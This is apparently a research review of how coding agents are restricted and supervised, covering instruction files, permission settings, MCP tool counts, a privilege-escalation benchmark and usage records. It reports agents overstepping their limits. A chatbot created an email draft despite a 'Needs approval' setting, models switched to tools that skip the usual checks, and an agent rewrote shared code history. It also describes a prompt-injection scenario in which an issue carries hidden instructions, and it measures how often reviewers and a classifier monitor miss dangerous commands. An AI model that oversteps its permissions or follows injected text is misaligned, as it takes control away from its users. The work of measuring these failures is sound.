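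In Jiang and Nam's study, a third of the repositories mention security, but in very few lines. The repositories average nearly five rule files each, so a repository has more chances to mention security than a single file does.

The 4.4% figure is uncertain. Sun and colleagues added 2.5% for security practices and 1.9% for access control to get it, but a table in the same paper lists access control at 1.0%. They also warn that 65 files cannot represent the whole collection.

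The definition of security is a bigger problem for anyone interested in agents. Most of the security instructions that Sun and colleagues quote concern the software that the agent writes, such as "Use Laravel's prepared statements to prevent SQL injection". Even their access control category covers who may log in to the finished product and what they may do there. An instruction never to push to the main branch restricts the agent itself, but a researcher could easily classify it as development process rather than security. The percentages are therefore a better measure of how often developers ask for secure software than of how often they restrict agents.

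Jiang and Nam's category for instructions aimed specifically at the model comes closer to covering restrictions. Half of the repositories they studied have such instructions, and 36% have rules about the model's behaviour, such as asking questions when a task is unclear. One developer wrote "Do not run test-teardown even if tests are successful", and added that they would run it themselves or ask for it.

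### Whether anyone uses the files

An instruction file can stay in a repository long after its author has stopped using the tool. Cursor declared the .cursorrules format obsolete in February 2025, for example, but repositories still contain .cursorrules files. One way to check whether a tool is in use is to look for work by agents in the same repository. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) examined 36,710 active software projects and found files that configure a coding agent in 4,738 of them, or 13%. In 3,392 of those 4,738, at least one commit (a saved set of changes) names an AI tool as co-author.

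There is direct evidence of AI use in about 72% of the repositories with instruction files. The share that used AI could be higher, since developers can use an agent without crediting it. But a credit doesn't show that the agent read the instruction file for that piece of work, or that it read the current version.

Studies disagree on how often developers revise instruction files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that between 59% and 67% of files, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit. In a sample of 100 later changes, 92 altered the instructions themselves. But Sun and colleagues found that 67% of .cursorrules files had never changed.

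The difference is probably due largely to which projects each study sampled. In Sun and colleagues' collection, 68.5% of repositories have a single contributor, and the median repository has only 29 commits. Many may be experiments with Cursor that their developers soon dropped. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues required repositories to have stars and signs of work by agents, which favours projects where someone would notice an outdated instruction.

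Experiments are needed to determine whether agents obey instruction files. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) detected no gain in correctness from typical instruction files in three Python projects.

None of these researchers could see private code. A bank's internal agent might have stricter instructions than a hobby project because mistakes are more serious. It might also have fewer written rules because the bank enforces them centrally. Public files don't show which is more common, so percentages from GitHub aren't reliable estimates for all deployments.

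### Written bans and enforced bans

A developer who writes a security rule in CLAUDE.md may also want the software to enforce it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measures how often Claude Code has a built-in control that could do this.

Yan collected 481 public files in August 2026 through GitHub's search, which ranks results by relevance and caps their number. The files are not a random sample, and many come from new projects with few or no stars. A program extracted every line or sentence containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not", 4,661 in all. A language model classed 870 of them as security-related, meaning that ignoring them could cause a security or privacy harm. It judged that a permission rule, sandbox setting or other built-in control could fully enforce 144 of those 870 (16.6%) without extra code.

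Two security practitioners then separately labelled 180 of the extracted passages without seeing the model's answers. They rejected most of its matches. The model tended to accept any rule that mentioned a command the software could block, even when the rule had a condition the software couldn't check. Under the strict standard, which required a control to cover the entire rule, the estimate fell to 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. One practitioner's looser reading gave 14.3%.

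The drop from 16.6% to 4.4% has two causes. Only 35% of the model's 144 matches were correct, which leaves about 50. The model also missed about a third of the real security rules, and its error rates imply a true total of roughly 1,160, not 870. Fifty out of 1,160 is a little over 4%.

These are some of the rules, with Yan's verdicts.

| Rule in CLAUDE.md | Built-in match? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
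| "do not run rails credentials" | Yes | A deny rule can block the command |
| "Never commit secrets or tokens" | No | No built-in control reads the contents of a commit |
| "commit and push only when asked" | Yes | An ask rule can require approval for the git commands |
| "run npm publish only when cutting a release" | No | The software can't tell whether this is a release |
| "delete the team only after all members have shut down" | No | The software can't see whether they have |

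The command in the top row belongs to Rails, a framework for building websites, and gives access to a project's encrypted passwords and keys. A developer can forbid it with a deny rule for commands that begin with `rails credentials`, but a rule that matches literal text may miss `bin/rails credentials:show`, which starts the same tool. Yan records whether a suitable control exists but does not test how well it works.

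The ban on committing secrets is worded much the same way, but it is far harder to enforce. The command `git commit` is identical whether the changes contain a password or a corrected typo. A deny rule would stop all commits, which is much more than the developer asked for. An ask rule would ask for approval of every commit, and a person would have to read the changes and notice the password. Blocking access to the project's password file would help, but the agent might still pick up a password from a log or the conversation.

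The usual solution is a secret scanner, a program that searches changes for text that looks like a password or key. Yan counts the ban as having no built-in match because a scanner is an extra tool. The developer may already run one, though CLAUDE.md would not necessarily show it. The 95.6% of rules without a match are therefore not all unprotected.

The model classified 446 of the 726 rules for which it had found no match as checkable with added code. It classified another 181 as requiring open-ended judgement and 99 as depending on information that the software can't access. Nobody checked these labels by hand, so they are only a rough guide.

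Matches are also hard to distinguish from near misses. Yan accepts an ask rule as a match for "commit and push only when asked", but lists "never merge to main, only the user does that" among the model's mistakes. An ask rule would put a person in control of either action, but it would also interrupt the agent even when the user had already asked for a commit. Someone could reasonably count both instructions as matches, or neither, so the range of 4% to 16% deserves more weight than any single figure in it.

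There are two further reasons to expect the figures to change. When a security practitioner read 50 complete files, the list of trigger words had caught only 63 of 95 security rules, and the missed rules may have matches more or less often than the others. Yan also ran the language model on 701 CLAUDE.md files from the collection of Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues. It found matches for 25.1% of the security rules, but nobody checked those labels by hand. If the model labeled matches as loosely as before, the strict figure would be much lower.

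Yan's definition of security includes rules about what the agent itself may do, which makes security rules appear more common. The 870 passages come from 201 of the 481 repositories (42%), compared with 14.8% of files in *Agent READMEs*. By the model's labels, the largest groups are rules about authorization or approval (290 passages) and destructive commands (248).

Contrived evaluations often include instructions not to do something that the model is still able to do. Yan's results suggest that this arrangement is quite ordinary, because many operators who write such a ban have no built-in way to block exactly what they mean. This answers a critic who might call the arrangement unrealistic because a sensible operator would block the action. Other parts of a test may still be very unusual.

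### Permission settings in repositories

A project can have permission rules that CLAUDE.md doesn't mention. Galster and colleagues found a settings file in 415 of the 2,525 repositories that use Claude Code, or 16.4%. This file can store shared permission rules, but it can hold other preferences too. Of the 4,738 repositories with any agent configuration, 4,463 have instruction files and only 101 have hooks, which can also block tool calls.

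In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) searched 10,008 public repositories and found 6,145 agent configuration files, a category that includes instruction files as well as settings. A program found declared permissions, such as a list of tools that an agent may use, in 31 of these files (0.5%).

For comparison, Madatha ran a similar search on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests whenever a project changes. Of 24,436 files that define these jobs, 8,158 (33.4%) declare permissions. Madatha takes the contrast as a sign that developers control agents less closely than older kinds of automation.

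The comparison is weaker than the gap suggests. GitHub Actions has a standard permissions section, so a program can find it easily. Agent files have no common format, and many are plain instructions where nobody would expect a permission setting. Including these files in the denominator almost guarantees a low percentage. A fairer comparison would use only files that can hold permission rules.

The program also produced six false matches, which Madatha removed by hand. The paper gives the total number of matches as 37 in one passage and 19 in another. Madatha did not measure how many real declarations the program missed, and with only 31 true cases, a few dozen missed files would double the result. Madatha calls the finding indicative, which seems right. The paper also proposes a product to fill the gap it measures, which is another reason for an independent count.

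Madatha's main finding is that about 10% of the configuration files are exact copies of files in other repositories. This percentage covers 6,145 agent files and 24,436 GitHub Actions files together, although Madatha presents it as a fact about agent configurations. The rate for agent files alone could be quite different.

These searches find only what developers store in a repository. A developer's personal settings and a company's central policy are usually kept elsewhere. A related study, *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026), notes that GitHub Copilot's settings are on GitHub's website, not in project files. A repository may also lack permission rules because its developer approves every command by hand.

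### Permissions in five commercial agents

Users of commercial agents often set permissions by clicking a button, so a search of public code can't find these settings. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) therefore tested the products directly in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They recorded which permissions a user could set and whether the agents kept to them.

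The same paper also reviews 21 systems from the research literature that let users set permissions for agents. Many of these try to reduce the number of decisions a user has to make, define permissions precisely, or enforce them with ordinary software that behaves the same way each time, but none does all three. The commercial agents mostly asked the user or had a language model decide. They were better at letting people change a permission later, which only six of the 21 research systems clearly allow.

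| Agent | What Michael and Roesner observed |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Controlled a remote browser for which users could set no permissions, and opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Asked the user by default. An optional model reviewer covered every tool in the session or none |
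| Claude Cowork | Gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder in a session that already had it |
| Claude chatbot | Offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool |

A product's name can be a poor guide to an agent's permissions, as ChatGPT's two modes show. Users approved every such action in chat mode but had no say over individual browser actions in agent mode. ChatGPT had its own safety checks, and it refused to send an email whose wording imitated an attack, but users couldn't adjust those checks.

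In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but they still applied when a user reopened an earlier session. The only remedies Michael and Roesner could find were the computer's own access controls and uninstalling the app.

These tests covered five products from two companies at one point in time, and the products change quickly. Michael and Roesner couldn't see the code, so they inferred how permissions worked from what the agents did. When a model handles approvals, the result may also differ from one run to the next. Even so, one observed case is enough to show that a setting doesn't always do what its label suggests.

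The clearest case is the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without asking even though its "Needs approval" setting was selected. The browser's technical log marked the action as not requiring approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The researchers found no way to prevent this except to block the tool entirely. Creating a draft is fairly harmless, and a user who has just asked for one may not want to be asked for approval. But someone who chose that setting and later told a survey that they approve everything Claude does would be mistaken, and would have no easy way to know it.

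## The tools published for agents

Developers often publish their MCP servers, so researchers can count tools more easily than permission settings. But the counts are easy to misread, because publishing a tool is only the first of several steps before an agent uses it.

Suppose a programmer writes an MCP server with a tool that deletes calendar events, and publishes the server on GitHub. Another developer downloads it and adds it to an agent's settings. The agent can then see the tool, but the model calls it only when requesting a deletion. Many published tools are never called, while a single download can lead to thousands of calls. If the owner runs the server online, agents can call its tools without anyone downloading it.

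### The AISI census

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counted tools published between November 2024, when Anthropic released MCP, and February 2026. The researchers searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, and added servers from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). From 73,338 candidates, they removed duplicates, projects without stars, projects that a language model judged not to be real servers, and servers with no clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

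A language model then sorted the tools into three groups:

- Perception tools gather information, for example by searching the web or querying a database.
- Reasoning tools process information, for example by doing calculations or planning a task.
- Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or clicking a button on a website.

People who sorted samples without seeing the model's answers agreed with the model 81% of the time. The "action" group is broad and includes both saving a note and transferring money.

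To estimate use, the researchers took monthly download figures from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, though they make up only 36% of published tools.

AISI's paper puts the starting figure for this rise at 27% throughout, but its blog post about the same census, *How are AI Agents used?*, puts it at 24%. The post may reflect an earlier version of the data, since several other numbers also differ slightly and its count of payment servers stops a month earlier. The paper's 27% is the better figure to use. The difference hardly affects the trend, and the early percentages are less reliable anyway because they are based on far fewer downloads, only about 80,000 in January 2025 compared with 14 million in February 2026.

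Tools for software development and other IT work account for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. The download figure probably overstates their share of use, because npm and PyPI mainly serve programmers. The share is about 80% in Smithery's usage counts, which include servers that run online.

The researchers also separated narrow tools, which work with one service such as a calendar, from general-purpose tools, which can operate any website or a whole computer. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, largely because of browser and computer control. Their share of published servers stayed near 21%, so the increase came from what people installed. This result is less certain than the rise in action tools, because human checkers agreed with the model's labels only 72% of the time.

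The growth of general-purpose tools makes permissions harder to interpret. If an operator allows a tool that deletes calendar events, a reader of the settings knows what the agent may do with it, but a browser tool may let the agent do almost anything the user can do on a website, from reading the news to closing a bank account.

A later count found far more tools. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, combined seven public directories in May 2026 and found 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers. Cohere describes this as a measure of supply, not adoption. The count depends heavily on where researchers look and what they exclude.

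### What the downloads measure

The AISI researchers could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. These figures count installations rather than uses. An agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time, while a developer who keeps a copy downloads it once. The researchers warn that the figures may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

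To calculate the 65% figure, the researchers also assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server, because download counts exist only for whole servers. If a server has three tools for reading files and seven for changing them, each download adds seven to the action count, even if the agent only ever reads. The rise therefore shows that people increasingly install servers with many action tools, not that 65% of what agents do is action. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the figure as a share of "total usage", and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved agents on company computers, repeats that description.

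On npm, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, so one popular browser tool could move the overall percentage by many points. The researchers recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so the census counts action tools added after a server's launch as if they had been there from the start.

According to AISI's post, the number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. The paper reports a rise from 47 to 1,578 by February 2026, about 34-fold. These figures don't measure how many payments agents have made. Published tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers seem to have grown roughly in line with everything else. Regulators still have reason to watch them, particularly the ones that send cryptocurrency directly, because such transfers can be impossible to reverse.

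### Excess privilege on GitHub's server

Excess privilege is access that an agent has but does not need for its task. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, lets agents read code, manage issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project) and start automated jobs. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of 1,470 working servers, counted 91 tools on it, while most servers had four or fewer.

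*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a developer who connects an agent to this server and asks it to summarize the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools and access to that repository alone. If the developer logs in with a classic access token (a password for software) with GitHub's broad "repo" permission, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the developer can reach. If one of the issues contains a hidden instruction to copy private code somewhere public, the agent has the access to do it.

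The counts of 91 and 40 probably differ because GitHub changed the server and because an operator can switch groups of tools on or off. In October 2025, for instance, GitHub (2025) merged the tools for creating and updating issues into one. The merged tool can do everything the two could, so a lower tool count doesn't necessarily mean less privilege.

The developer can reduce unneeded access through the server's settings or the token. As of June 2026, GitHub's server turns on five groups of tools by default (GitHub, 2026), including those for repositories, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to code). An operator can choose other groups, pick individual tools or turn on read-only mode, which removes tools that make changes, even those the operator has requested by name.

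The token's permissions are a firmer limit than read-only mode, which controls what the server offers but doesn't change what the token permits. If the agent can also run shell commands and read the file containing the token, it could bypass the server and use the token to write to GitHub. Classic tokens are also coarse, since listing automated jobs and starting one both require the "repo" permission. GitHub's newer, fine-grained tokens can restrict access to reading a single repository.

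If the developer next asks the agent to fix a failing build, the agent needs write access to the code, and the task after that may involve another repository. The developer would have to replace the token constantly to keep it narrow enough for each task, so developers understandably grant broad access once and leave it.

### What the code of MCP servers can do

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from the directory MCP Market for functions that use sensitive resources. They found network functions in 1,438 of them (56%) and system functions, such as ones that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%). File functions appeared in 613 (24%) and low-level memory functions in 25.

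These figures measure what published code can do, not whether it has more privileges than it needs. A weather server has to use the network, for example, and a server that runs tests has to start programs. The scan also doesn't show whether a model could direct a function at any file or address, or whether the programmer fixed the target in advance. Still, MCP servers often run with the full rights of the user's account, so a badly written or malicious server could misuse these functions without a separate permission check.

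Li and colleagues also conclude, without support from their numbers, that less popular servers make more use of dangerous functions. They base this on the 1,837 function calls their results attribute to servers with ten stars or fewer. But the entries appear to count servers, not function calls, because the totals for all the popularity bands add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, and the network and system columns add up to 1,438 and 1,237. The 1,837 is large only because most servers have few stars, and dividing by the number of servers in each band gives a different result.

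| GitHub stars | Servers | Use network functions | Use system functions | Use file functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular servers are more likely to contain system and file functions. This doesn't necessarily make them more dangerous, because popular projects tend to be larger, which gives a scan more code to find matches in. But an operator shouldn't assume that a well-known server has limited access.

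### Connected and called tools

All of these catalogues cover public servers. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, companies use internal MCP servers more than public ones.

Settings on users' machines provide evidence that agents are connected to published tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a detector that uses configuration files to find agents someone has set up, even when they aren't running. It reads only files in the user's profile, so it misses servers listed in a project's own folder.

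Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work, reports more than five million tool calls every working day through its MCP server. This total doesn't separate reading a ticket from deleting one, so judging how risky or reversible the calls are requires more detailed usage records.

| Source | What it counts | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Tools on 19,388 public servers, and installations of 3,854 of them | Published and downloaded |
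| Cohere | Tools in seven public directories | Published |
| Microsoft | Tools offered by 1,470 servers that researchers started | Published |
| Li and colleagues | Sensitive functions in the code of 2,562 applications | Published |
| *Detecting Shadow AI* | Agent settings on company computers | Connected |
| Atlassian | Calls to its own server | Called |

### Whether agents choose more power than they need

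An agent with more privilege than it needs may never use the excess. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 invented scenarios in eight fields. In each scenario, a model gets a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools have ordinary privileges and three have more than the task needs.

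In one scenario, a user asks to assign an employee to a different manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, which applies its usual checks and logs the change. A more powerful tool writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks.

The ordinary tools also return temporary errors, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance. The model has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. It counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried every ordinary one.

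Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa repeat the six-of-11 result without mentioning the errors, but readers need to know about the errors to understand it. GPT-5.2 was over-privileged in 53 scenarios. It chose a powerful tool first in only five of them, and in 35 it had already tried two ordinary tools.

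In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. In their version, the first call to each ordinary tool fails and a second call succeeds. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used a powerful tool and the share it completed without one.

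| Model | Powerful tool first | Before trying every ordinary tool | At any point | Completed without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9% | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
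| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

The second column of percentages uses the original measure. This measure overstates how readily models choose powerful tools, because they rarely choose one before something has gone wrong. But it also misses many escalations. For example, it doesn't count cases where a model tries all three ordinary tools and then uses a powerful one. Kimi K2.5 usually did this, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked.

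Claude's rates were low partly because it gave up. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, and it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means. A user might prefer this if a payroll database were at risk, but would not if they wanted the job finished overnight.

When the system prompt told models to use minimum permissions and retry at the same level of privilege, Qwen3.5-397B's rate on the original measure fell from 38.4% to 9.9%. When the researchers also labelled each tool with its level of privilege, the rate fell to 2.9%, and the model completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool. With labels alone, models mostly tried more of the ordinary tools before escalating anyway.

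General safety training did not have the same effect. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to refuse harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because the request to change an employee's manager is harmless and the problem is in how the agent carries it out.

The rates are quite unstable. Adding irrelevant notes about response times to the tool descriptions raised DeepSeek's rate from 18.6% to 30.7%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The finding that errors lead many models to use more powerful tools is better supported than any single percentage. With no errors, the two small Qwen models in the rerun used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios.

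Real agents sometimes have a choice like the one in ToolPrivBench. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that could do the same job on GitHub with a browser, a command line or GitHub's server. Tools also fail often. In Microsoft's automated tests of MCP servers, a language model judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results marked as successful described errors. That rate is probably higher than in normal use, because many servers need a login that the testing program didn't have.

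But a missing login is not a temporary fault, so retrying would not fix it. An agent that switches to another tool may be doing what its user wants. ToolPrivBench also has no permission rules and no person to approve calls, so any call to the database tool goes through. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the same call would normally bring up a permission prompt.

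## Usage records and surveys of how much agents do unsupervised

A permission prompt protects a database only if the software shows it and someone reads it. Public code and tool catalogues don't show how often that happens. Companies that run coding agents can learn more because they have records of what the agents did and when users stepped in. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have published figures. For agents in other industries, the best evidence comes from a survey of people who build them and a review of product documentation.

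### How long Claude Code works between messages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed of the company studies. It covers records from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from beginning to end, but on the API they could examine only single tool calls because they had no reliable way to tell which requests came from the same piece of work.

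A turn in Claude Code begins when the model starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

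The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed, and that existing models could handle more independence than people give them. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Turn length is a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn and a user may watch a long turn from start to finish.

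Experienced users review fewer actions in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

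That is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before, because a user who auto-approves can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and has to interrupt it instead. The experienced users may also have been unusually heavy users who wanted auto-approve from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

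Claude Code also stops on its own, more often than users interrupt it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35% of the stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. A contrived evaluation in which nobody answers questions therefore removes an option that agents regularly use in practice.

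A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

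A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around 10 actions per user prompt on average, sometimes more than 100. It took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

How much an agent does per prompt also depends on how well the user knows the task. A prompt led to about five actions in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice and about 12 where the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the specific task, so an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a Python script must enforce counts as an expert. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors, each step on their five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps that compounds to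 about 41%, much less than the raw difference, so a good deal of the gap seems to come from the tasks experts bring.

The kind of work also changed. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, including deployment and configuration, rose from 14% to 21%. This matters for supervision because a deployment mistake can affect a live system immediately, whereas someone may review a bad edit before it has any effect.

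Both sets of Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions. They exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. This use includes jobs that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard, so the best records omit the least supervised work.

### How Claude rated nearly a million tool calls

The February study's other set of records is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. Staff could not read the calls for privacy reasons, so they had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using context that included the system prompt and the conversation so far. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that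 it was working independently.

The researchers set no fixed criteria for the scores in between and relied on Claude's general judgement. They then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores in each group. These are some of the groups that scored high on either scale.

| What the agents were doing | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as normal features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
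| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Running routine checks on the health of a system | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions but not very meaningful on their own. For example, the cryptocurrency row's score of 2.2 seems low for an agent that trades autonomously, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It also expects many of the riskiest groups, such as the one in the top row, to be security tests. Records of real use therefore include contrived evaluations, which are probably most common among the calls that look most alarming.

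Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. It classified 73% as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure counts a person who chats with an agent as involved, even if the agent asks for no approvals. When staff checked Claude's labels by hand, its "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes found a human where there was none, for example when an agent was moderating a message that someone had written. Anthropic therefore regards its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But people may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see, which would raise the true figure.

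Human involvement was less common on more complex tasks. Claude identified it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason is that few people will approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, and a single job can involve many calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job with 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. They are almost certainly not spread evenly, because an agent that sends customer emails will do it repeatedly, while one that edits code may never take an irreversible action. A low rate per call can still mean a much higher rate per job, but Anthropic can't calculate the rate per job without a way to link calls into jobs.

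### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, however, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because most commands are routine and a careful reviewer might well approve 97% of them. Plans are also a poor comparison, because people often reject a plan just to ask for changes.

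A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions, and about 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language, such as `python`. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so the second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first. If both percentages refer to all active users, which is the natural reading, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

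Searches of public repositories miss personal rules like these, which helps to explain why they turned up so few.

The 25% figure is a share of sessions, so people who start many sessions count for more. It doesn't show how many of those sessions ran in a sandbox or container. It also isn't an updated measurement of the auto-approve rates in the February study, which compared users by experience.

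Anthropic gives these habits as one reason for changing the default. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Customers on the Enterprise plan and on cloud services had to opt in at first. In October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as the `python` one, so a user with such a rule gets a check they didn't have before. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

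Any measure of human approval taken after the change will probably be lower than one taken before it, even if nobody's attitude has changed.

### A trial of human reviewers

Anthropic also reports a direct test of whether people read permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. The researchers also tested auto mode on the same commands.

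Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Readers can calculate how many commands both blocked from the published totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%, so adding a tester as a second check behind auto mode would have helped very little. Testers also became less attentive as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

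The artificial setting probably lowered the testers' score. They worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose. A developer whose company's database was at risk would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more likely to carry over to real work, because it fits the ordinary experience of answering the same question dozens of times.

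Auto mode's 89% may also be too high for real work. The researchers used clearly dangerous commands, while an agent that oversteps usually does something that looks like a sensible way to finish the job. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% (about nine) of the 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

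In most of the misses that staff examined, the second model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

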